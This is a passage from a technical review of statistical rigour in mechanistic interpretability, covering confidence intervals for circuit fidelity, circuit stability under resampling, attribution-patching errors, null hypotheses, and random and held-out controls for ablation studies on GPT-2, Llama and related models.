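| MNIST, 256 most variable neurons | 0.990 | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| MNIST, 256 most variable neurons | 0.990 | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
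| MNIST, neurons merged into 256 | 0.984 | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
| Indirect object, 3 heads | 0.964 | 0.90 | over 2,000 | 110 |
| Indirect object, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
| Indirect object, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.95 | over 2,000 | 357 |

After 2,000 runs on the indirect object task, the Hoeffding half-widths were about 0.070 and the betting half-widths about 0.005. All five circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972, so their Hoeffding intervals all overlapped. Even the betting intervals for the 3-head and 7-head circuits overlapped.

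Adaptive sampling, which concentrates on past failures, did not save runs in these experiments. Over five repetitions, ordinary sampling took a median of 1,217 runs to show that a borderline MNIST network exceeded 0.90, while adaptive sampling took 3,800. Ordinary sampling had the lower median even when the task was to show that a poor network fell below 0.70, at 88 runs against 118.

In each setting, the intervals from the betting sequences covered the true value at least as often as their nominal level across 500 simulated studies. Some of these studies checked the results every ten runs and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The lowest coverage was 93.0 per cent, for a nominal 90 per cent.

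These guarantees hold only for a single score chosen in advance. A researcher who scans many components can divide $\delta$ by the number of components (the Bonferroni correction). For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, getting a fixed-sample Hoeffding half-width of 0.05 would then take 1,732 runs per head instead of 738.

### What an interval leaves out

More runs narrow the confidence interval around whatever quantity the researcher chose, even if it was the wrong one. For instance, the name mover head L9H9 has a far larger effect under denoising than under noising. With enough prompts, both effects would have tiny standard errors, but neither interval would indicate the size of the other effect.

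In the MNIST experiment, the network with the 256 most variable neurons scored 0.990 when each neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 0.689 at 50 per cent, where none of the reduced networks reached 0.90. The score also depended on the measure of agreement. In a separate test at 50 per cent, counting matching predictions gave 0.674, while a measure based on the full output probabilities gave 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from mild to severe.

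Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 also changes the estimand. If a patch restores 140 per cent of the logit difference on one prompt and 60 per cent on another, the plain average is 100 per cent, but the average of the limited scores is 80 per cent. Limiting counts the overshoot as full restoration, so the confidence interval for the limited average does not show how often overshooting occurs.

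## How far component scores and circuits change with the data and the method

A confidence interval describes one score, but researchers more often publish a circuit, which they obtain by scoring thousands of edges and keeping those with the highest scores. They might have kept different edges if they had used another sample of prompts or another scoring method. Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the prompts or the method change.

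They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. The first is indirect object identification. The second is subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer the singular or plural verb that matches the subject. The third is greater-than, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with two digits above 45.

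### Edge attribution patching

To measure every edge's natural indirect effect exactly, Méloux and colleagues count two runs per edge and prompt. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is about 6.5 million runs. Most researchers therefore use a faster approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $a$ be the activation an edge carries on the clean prompt, $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and $Y$ the output metric. EAP estimates the effect of patching the edge as

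$$(a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}.$$

Wu, Tonin and Cevher explain in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that one backward pass gives the gradient for every edge, so scoring the whole network takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt.

The formula extends a straight line from the clean run. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that it assumes $a$ and $a'$ are close. Suppose moving the activation a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $a$ to $a'$ changes the metric by $2\lambda - \lambda^2$. The slope at the start is 2, so EAP predicts a change of 2, but the full patch changes the metric by only 1. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In this example the average slope is 1, which matches the effect of the full patch.

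The errors can be large in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP scores with exact patching and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which mainly shows that the two sets of scores agree poorly, although the paper interprets it as a sign that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are. An $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, and a least-squares line between two equally spread sets of scores has a slope equal to their correlation.

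### Variation between prompts and uncertainty about the mean

Méloux and colleagues computed the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) of each edge's score across prompts in GPT-2 small. It was around 0.5 for exact scores and often above 1 for EAP scores. They conclude that an edge's effect is highly variable and that EAP adds noise, so identifying a circuit from a limited sample is risky.

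That conclusion needs further argument, because a circuit depends on the average score over many prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5 per cent of the mean, if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and 10 per cent if it is 1. We can therefore estimate an edge's average effect quite precisely even when its effect varies greatly between prompts.

The higher coefficient of variation for EAP is also ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues report that EAP scores generally have both a lower standard deviation and a lower mean than exact scores. The coefficient rises because the mean shrinks proportionally more. Underestimating the mean is a bias, which, unlike noise, does not disappear with more prompts.

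### How much the circuits overlap

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

They made 100 bootstrap resamples of each data set by drawing prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole EAP-IG procedure on each resample. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new data sets from the same generator. The table shows the mean index over pairs of circuits.

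| Model and task | Bootstrap | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
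| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means that they share 72 per cent of their edges, and 0.8 means 89 per cent. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index under the bootstrap is above 0.8. The only circuit in the table that passes is the one for GPT-2 small on agreement, which has a perfect score but consists of a single edge.

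They take the averages as evidence that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to rewording. But the bootstrap is meant to mimic drawing new data sets of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. Something else probably differed between the experiments. On the indirect object task, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15 per cent with new data sets. A difference in the size of the data sets or of the circuits could explain both this gap and the one between the columns.

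### Changing the settings

Overlap could fall much further when Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the method. For Llama-Instruct on greater-than, they compared seven configurations with the most typical circuit, which had 28 edges. One configuration differed by taking the median across prompts instead of the sum, and by using counterfactual values as replacements instead of means. Its circuit had 10 edges and shared three with the typical circuit, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. On the indirect object task, a variant that averages the gradient at the two endpoints shared one edge with the typical circuit, for an index of 0.071.

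The second result is weak evidence of instability because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts. Neither explained the model well enough to count as a rival to the other. The greater-than circuits are better evidence, since they disagreed with the model on only about 20 per cent of prompts.

Circuits of different sizes can also agree and still have a low Jaccard index. In the original Llama model, one configuration selected 448 edges for the indirect object task, while the typical circuit had seven. Their index was 0.016, or 7/448, so the large circuit contained all of the small one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger. Across random seeds, its indirect object circuits had a median Jaccard index of 0.53 but a containment of 0.93. The index was 205 times that of two random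 sets of edges of the same sizes.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues made counterfactual inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the relative spread of the Jaccard index was greatest at an amplitude of about 0.2. The estimand depends on the amplitude, so not all of these changes are errors. Only differences between circuits found at the same amplitude show how unstable the estimate of a single quantity is.

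### How much comes from cutting the ranking

A circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, so a small change in a score near the cutoff can change the circuit. Suppose two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 1.02, each estimated with an independent standard error of 0.05. The estimates will rank them in the wrong order in 39 per cent of samples. Keeping one edge instead of the other makes little difference to the network's behaviour, but it lowers the Jaccard index as much as swapping two edges with very different scores would.

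A few edges near the cutoff can account for a low index. Suppose that 10 edges score far above the cutoff and 20 are so close to it that each has an even chance of being selected. Two runs then share about $10 + 20 \times \tfrac14 = 15$ edges out of the $10 + 20 \times \tfrac34 = 25$ that appear in either. The index is about 0.6, close to the bootstrap average, even though every score may be precise to within 5 per cent. EAP-IG can magnify the effect because it also deletes edges left without a connection at either end, so losing one borderline edge can remove others.

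This is an inference from arithmetic, and no study has measured what share of the instability arises this way. Méloux and colleagues say they cannot rule out sensitivity to a few borderline edges, and some of their results fit this explanation. When they varied many settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 circuits together contained only 464 different edges out of 32,491, so the methods agreed on excluding almost the entire network. But only a handful of edges appeared in over 80 per cent of circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10 per cent.

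Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, isolated the effect of the cutoff by scoring the edges for a prompt once and then pruning them with different thresholds. Across nine settings, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B, lower than the bootstrap average. These values overstate how much circuits would vary in ordinary use because Parekh deliberately chose thresholds that prune different parts of the graph. In a grid of 25 settings, edges that survived every time had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only once. Pruning by influence makes some gap inevitable, but its size suggests that most of the changes involve weak edges.

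Parekh adapted the method from stability selection, which statisticians introduced in 2010. Stability selection reruns a variable selection procedure on random subsamples and keeps the variables that the procedure selects often. It guarantees a limit on false selections under certain assumptions, but Parekh's fixed list of thresholds does not satisfy those assumptions.

If sampling error near a cutoff makes circuits unstable, they should become more stable as the number of prompts grows. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found such a steady increase in stability in vision transformers. But more prompts would not make scoring methods with different biases agree, so sampling error near the cutoff is unlikely to explain why two working greater-than circuits shared only three edges.

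### Conductance scores

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the formula behind EAP-IG. Let the input move from the counterfactual to the clean prompt in $K$ equal steps. Write $a^k$ for an edge's activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient:

$$(a^K - a^0)\,\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k.$$

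This gives every step the same weight, although the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Conductance instead weights each gradient by the change in activation during its own step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

Wu and colleagues construct a network with two branches whose outputs add up. Over three equal stretches of the input's path, the first branch's activation changes by $\tfrac13$, 1 and $\tfrac13$, and the output responds with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. The branch therefore contributes $\tfrac23$ to the output. The second branch's activation changes by 1 each time with a slope of $\tfrac13$, so it contributes 1. Conductance returns exactly these contributions. EAP-IG gives the second branch 1 but the first $\tfrac53 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac{10}{9}$, and so ranks them in the wrong order. (Wu and colleagues print both EAP-IG scores three times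 as large, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

Conductance provably ranks branches correctly when the branches' contributions add up. In a real transformer they do not simply add up, so the case for conductance also depends on experiments. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, one template at a time. They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across prompt sets as much as or more than those found with EAP-IG.

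However, the new circuits were not consistently more faithful to the model. Wu and colleagues note that a method could get a perfect stability score by returning the same circuit for every task. Conductance does not do this, since its circuits reproduce the behaviour about as well as those from EAP-IG. The improvement in stability shows that some of the earlier variation came from the scoring formula rather than the network.

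### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues then found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the agreement prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

One example applies the circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it one 0.07 higher. With the borrowed circuit, the wrong form's probability was 0.22 higher. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, and the prompts differ in structure as well as wording. The verb must agree with the first noun,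 "senators", in the first prompt and with the second noun, "parent", in the second. Both are cases of subject–verb agreement, but a model might use a different method to find the subject in each.

On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.31 to 0.34 in models with few nonzero weights and 0.37 to 0.38 in two ordinary models. Wu and colleagues had hoped that the sparse models would have to reuse one circuit for all templates. Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but also more between unrelated tasks.

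If a model uses different circuits for different templates, scores averaged over a mixed data set depend on each template's share of the prompts. In a random sample of 100 prompts from two equally common templates, each template's share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Bootstrap resampling also changes these shares, which may explain some of the instability Méloux and colleagues found. Survey statisticians avoid this problem by fixing each group's share of the sample, and researchers could do the same with templates.

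### Many circuits and one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits can compute the same thing. In their main task, the model must copy a token from earlier in the prompt. It reads A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again, and should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. Three draws per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges whose resample ablation changes the output by less than a set amount.

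The average Jaccard index between two circuits from the same band ranged from 0.385 to 0.795 across models. It was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower for circuits from different bands. In the largest model, 21 to 27 per cent of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet a circuit from one draw was about as accurate on another draw's prompts as on its own, with a ratio of 0.990 to 1.017. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit.

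To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one cue the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it answers from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the index was 0.211 between circuits for different rules and 0.789 between circuits for the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

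Because the two rules in this control give different answers, it shows only that the tests can separate routes that perform different jobs, not that they can separate routes that perform the same job. In an OR network, where either of two components is enough, a circuit with only component A and a circuit with only component B have a Jaccard index of zero, yet each works perfectly on every prompt. The accuracy tests would not distinguish them, even though they may compute the answer differently.

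### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that small changes to the data leave a circuit unchanged. Their procedure works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the data set with probability $p$, and run the algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
3. Include a component if its selection rate is above a threshold $\tau$ with high confidence, exclude it if its rejection rate is, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit omits the undecided components.

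The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits, each adding, removing or replacing one example. An edit can affect a run only if the edited example is not deleted. With $r$ edits, all the edited examples are deleted in a share $p^r$ of the runs, so a component's selection rate can fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$, which matches Anani and colleagues' formula for $r$. In their experiments on images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which allows one edit.

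The theorem as stated is a stronger claim, that the decision about the component stays the same. But suppose the algorithm selects an edge whenever one particular prompt is absent. On data without that prompt, the edge has a selection rate of 100 per cent. Adding the prompt lowers the rate to 60 per cent, which is still a majority but below 95 per cent, so the procedure would now abstain. The argument does guarantee that no edit within the limit can turn a certified inclusion into a certified exclusion.

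One edit is also a small change compared with the bootstrap, which leaves out about 37 of every 100 original prompts, the equivalent of replacing about 37. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits, but with $\tau = 0.95$, guaranteeing that many requires deleting 99 per cent of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large data set.

Abstaining also makes circuits smaller. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched the accuracy of the best EAP-IG circuit with 12.9 per cent of the network's edges instead of 30 per cent. Certified circuits in ResNet-101 classified 94 per cent of a set of difficult photographs correctly, compared with 7 per cent for the full network. Such gains in accuracy on images are harder to interpret, because Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, and a circuit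 that always answered with its own class would score 100 per cent.

### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are factual. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of about 0.8 under paraphrase, while Wu and colleagues found almost none between some templates. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a data set before selecting a circuit, while Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each prompt. Averaging may have raised the overlap by preserving the edges that many prompts share. Researchers could test this by applying both procedures to the same prompts. They could also estimate how much of the instability is sampling error by adding prompts until the overlap stops rising.

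Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same measurements. In the OR network, someone who defines a circuit by its edges would report two circuits, while someone who defines it by what it computes might report one. The choice matters when a researcher wants to remove a behaviour, because they must disable both components. To explain how the network can produce the answer, describing either component may be enough.

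The word "task" causes a similar problem. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. The claim that a model uses one circuit for a task would then be true by definition, whereas experiments can test the claim if researchers define the task in advance. The number of tasks would also depend on how much circuits must overlap to count as the same.

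## Null hypotheses, matched controls and held-out tests

A researcher can find the same circuit in every sample of prompts even if it matters no more to the task than other parts of the network. Testing whether a component matters more requires a null hypothesis, which describes the scores to expect if the component were unimportant. The obvious null, that ablating the component has exactly zero effect on average, is almost always false for network components. It is often plausible for covariates, since a blood measurement may be unrelated to a disease once the other measurements are known.

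### Why an effect of exactly zero is a weak null

Almost any change to the residual stream affects the logits, if only through the final normalisation step. Ablating a component therefore nearly always changes the output a little, unless the component never activates.

Suppose that ablating a head raises the loss by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With 100 prompts the standard error is 0.005, so the effect is undetectable. With 40,000 prompts it is 0.00025, and the effect is four standard errors from zero. More prompts cost little, so a patient researcher can reject the null for nearly every component. (The zero-importance problem for covariates is a different one, because it arises when the true value really is zero.)

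Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found an effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero but very small. The study tested whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on what caused the answer. The models read multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then edited the activations along a direction that encodes which option the sentence named, and measured the shift in the model's predictions for the first token of its explanation. The shift was scaled so that changing the sentence itself gives a value of 1. In Qwen3-8B, one such edit had an effect of 0.000116 (95 per cent interval 0.000008 to 0.000224), about a hundredth of one per cent of the effect of changing the sentence.

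### A minimum effect size

One alternative is to choose the smallest effect $\delta$ that matters and count a component as important only if its whole confidence interval lies outside the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, more prompts would only make it clearer that the head with an effect of 0.001 is unimportant.

The choice of $\delta$ is arbitrary unless the scale has a natural reference point. Eftekharizadeh's scale has one, and the study treats anything between −0.10 and 0.10 as practically zero, but it applies this range only to the control directions. The tested direction needs only an interval that excludes zero and an effect at least twice that of the controls, with some allowance for sampling error. Llama-3.2-1B met all the conditions with an effect of 0.00047, which even a 1 per cent minimum effect would have ruled out.

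A researcher who sets a minimum effect size can also reject components that matter jointly. In the earlier network with ten identical components, ablating one had an effect of only $\tfrac{1}{100}$, so the researcher would need to apply the minimum to the group as a whole.

### Random and layer-matched controls

Another alternative is to compare a set of components with random sets of the same size. If $b$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the p-value is

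$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}.$$

Comparing the chosen set with random sets tests the null hypothesis that the chosen set does no more damage than a typical one, so adding prompts alone won't make an ordinary component look special. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random sets and 0.002 with the 500 random directions that *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses.

Ablating arbitrary units can do a lot of damage. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), mean-ablating the 1 per cent of units most responsive to a grammatical contrast lowered performance by 7.88 per cent on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent, so only about a quarter of the damage was due to selecting the most responsive units.

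A single random set of attention heads is a poor control. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show this for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They studied twelve sets of 100 heads, each set selected by a different version of a score for attention to relevant parts of an image. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how far the answer followed that part. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and no selected set clearly beat its random sets. Two earlier studies had each used only one random set.

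The other test hid the image from the heads, and the random sets all scored close to zero. Two of the selected sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, which was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. Whether the same heads stand out from random ones can therefore depend on the intervention.

Random sets drawn from the whole network may also differ from the chosen set in depth. Ablating an early head can disturb more of the later computation than ablating a late one. Layer-matched controls remove this difference because they have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. Suppose a head in the first layer has an effect of 0.12, which puts it in the top 5 per cent of the network but only in the middle of its own layer. Its effect would exceed a minimum of 0.05 and be large compared with random heads from the whole network, but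 not compared with other heads in its layer.

The depth of the ablated heads may have affected a result in Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They found that ablating heads sensitive to the abstract structure of everyday reasoning problems reduced the match between the model's answers and people's less than ablating random heads did. The abstract heads tend to lie in later layers than the heads sensitive to content, and the random controls, five sets of each size, were not matched by layer.

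Researchers can also match on other properties. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that ablating one head did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activation sizes, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large output weights. Neither ratio is wrong, but if large output weights are part of why a head matters, matching on them removes some of the effect under study. As in conditional permutation, the result depends on what researchers choose to hold fixed.

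If a component comes from a fitting procedure, its control should come from the same procedure. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found an effect of 0.0028, well above that of random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations, but directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. The control edits should also match the tested edits in size. In the 1B model that met the criterion, edits along the tested direction were roughly three times as large as those along one kind of control direction and roughly twelve times as large as those along the other, which could explain why the tested direction had a larger effect.

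### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

Researchers usually score every component, keep the highest-scoring ones, and report how large their effects are. The reported effects are too large, because a component is more likely to be among the highest-scoring if sampling error raised its score.

Suppose all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have a true effect of 0.05, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. The five highest estimates will average about 0.16, roughly three times the true effect. If a researcher measures the same five heads on new prompts, the expected average of the new estimates is 0.05.

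Comparing the five heads with random sets does not help if the comparison uses the same prompts that were used to choose them. On those prompts, the top five have the highest average of all 481 million possible sets of five heads, so no random set can have a higher one. With 1,000 random sets, the p-value will nearly always be about 0.001, even when all the heads are equally important.

The remedy is to split the prompts at random before scoring anything, select components on one half, and measure both the selected components and the controls on the other half. LOCO splits the data for a similar reason, since choosing components is also a kind of fitting. Measuring on half the prompts makes each standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large, which matters little when prompts are easy to generate.

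Selection bias is largest when sampling error is large compared with the differences between components. If the standard error in the example were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the top five would average 0.061. Selection bias also affects choices about the method. Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to make design choices and another for the final test. For one type of edit in Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was 0.0018 on the first set, with an interval that excluded zero. On the final test it was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

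### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026) applied several of these checks to a common experiment. The task is to continue a repeated list of four words, so after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" the model should predict "w4". Huang generated 200 examples, used 100 to select the five heads whose ablation most reduced the log-probability of the correct word, and kept the other 100 for testing.

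Huang first found a mistake in existing ablation code. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per token. The attention block joins the outputs of its twelve heads into one list of 768 numbers, then multiplies the list by a matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. To remove a head, the code must set its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, which removed a slice of every head's contribution and left the rest of the intended head's contribution in place. The scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five lists shared no heads.

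Held-out prompts might not reveal this error, because the faulty code removes the same slice every time and could give very stable scores. Detecting it requires testing the code directly. Huang's tests check that the intervention zeroes the intended head's numbers and leaves all others unchanged.

The outcome metric can also hide an effect. Huang used addition problems as a comparison task, and GPT-2 small got none of them right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Accuracy on the copying task was 99.5 per cent, but a head can matter for that task without changing which word the model ranks first. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, or a probability of about 44 per cent. A fall of 0.41 in log-probability would reduce the probability to about 29 per cent, which could still be the highest of any word.

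On the held-out examples, ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.353 to 0.474. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads, and none of the 1,000 random sets reached 0.412. The random sets could include the selected heads, which account for about half of the 0.029. All 144 heads ranked almost the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so selection bias was probably small here.

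These results show that the five heads matter for copying, but not that they are specialised for it. Four of them are in the first two layers, whose output most of the network can use. To test specificity, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, with a p-value of 0.078. The selected heads' effect on addition was 0.273, about two thirds of their effect on copying. Huang then ran a larger version with 500 examples per task and had committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

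The same tests in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, gave a difference of 0.492 and a p-value of 0.001. Task specificity may therefore differ between models, but addition is a weak comparison task because neither model can add. A change in the log-probability of the correct sum may mostly reflect which numbers the model tends to predict after a question of this form. The study also used only zero ablation and one random split of the prompts.

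### Circuits that matter for every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar lack of specificity in a wider study of six tasks and five models, using 1,000 examples to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. For most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of each. But ablating the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. With circuits found by EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With circuits found by a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

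The circuits shared many components, mostly MLP blocks, with an average Jaccard index of 0.56 between tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but the important neurons mostly changed from one example to the next. Random controls can therefore show that a circuit is important, but a claim about one task also needs other tasks' circuits as controls.

### Testing the circuit hypothesis

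Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had earlier turned three ideal properties of a circuit into formal tests:

- *Preservation.* The circuit should perform as well as the full model. The null is that the circuit scores higher than the model on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs.
- *Localisation.* Without the circuit, the model should lose the ability entirely. The null is that the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
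- *Minimality.* The circuit should have no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of the added edges. The null for each original edge is that removing it matters more than removing at least 90 per cent of the added ones, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

They tested six circuits. Two are in transformers compiled from programs, so their correct circuits are known. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

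| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit passes when the test does not reject the null, so a test with too little data will pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their preservation and localisation tests miss a real failure. With plenty of data, the preservation test can reject a circuit over a trivial difference, as a test of an exact-zero null can, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. It would fail a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every input, but pass one that scores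 far above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the rest.

They therefore added easier tests that compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90 per cent the size of the model. Both circuits failed the minimality test partly because they were too large. About 20 per cent of the edges in the first circuit and 50 per cent in the second could be removed with little loss.

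When Shi and colleagues knocked out either of these two circuits by replacing its values with those from counterfactual inputs, the output changed more than when they knocked out the entire model. Knocking out the entire model gives its ordinary output on the counterfactual prompt, whereas knocking out only the circuit mixes values from two prompts. This mixing may cause some of the damage. The pattern disappeared when they used zero ablation instead.

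### Networks with random weights

All these controls come from inside the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead proposes using a network of the same design with random weights as a control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability methods can similarly find structure in networks that have learned nothing.

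In the paper's main test, the researcher applies a method to the trained network and to many randomised copies, then computes a p-value with the same formula as for random components. The paper reports results for probes on the language model BERT and 100 randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on the randomised copies only at the middle layers.

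A third test used probes on Pythia-160M to predict a place's coordinates from its name. The randomised copies of the model kept the trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. The random layers lowered this to about 0.38, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly.

A random network still passes on much of the information in a review's words, and a probe can learn to use it. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore measures what training adds, which is why *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null".

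Autoencoders give similar results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on randomised versions of those models. Heap and colleagues had a language model describe what activates each latent, then scored how well the description identified the activating tokens. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often close, and both were well above those for a control with meaningless input. But latents from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on a one-layer language model and on chess models in which trained and random networks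 did score differently.

Random networks are less useful as a control for ablation. A network with random weights cannot identify an indirect object, so ablation cannot reduce its performance, and almost any circuit in a trained model would outperform it. The comparison is more informative if the metric is how closely the ablated network matches its original output, because this can also be measured in a random network. For most ablation studies, comparison with randomly chosen components of the trained network is a harder test.

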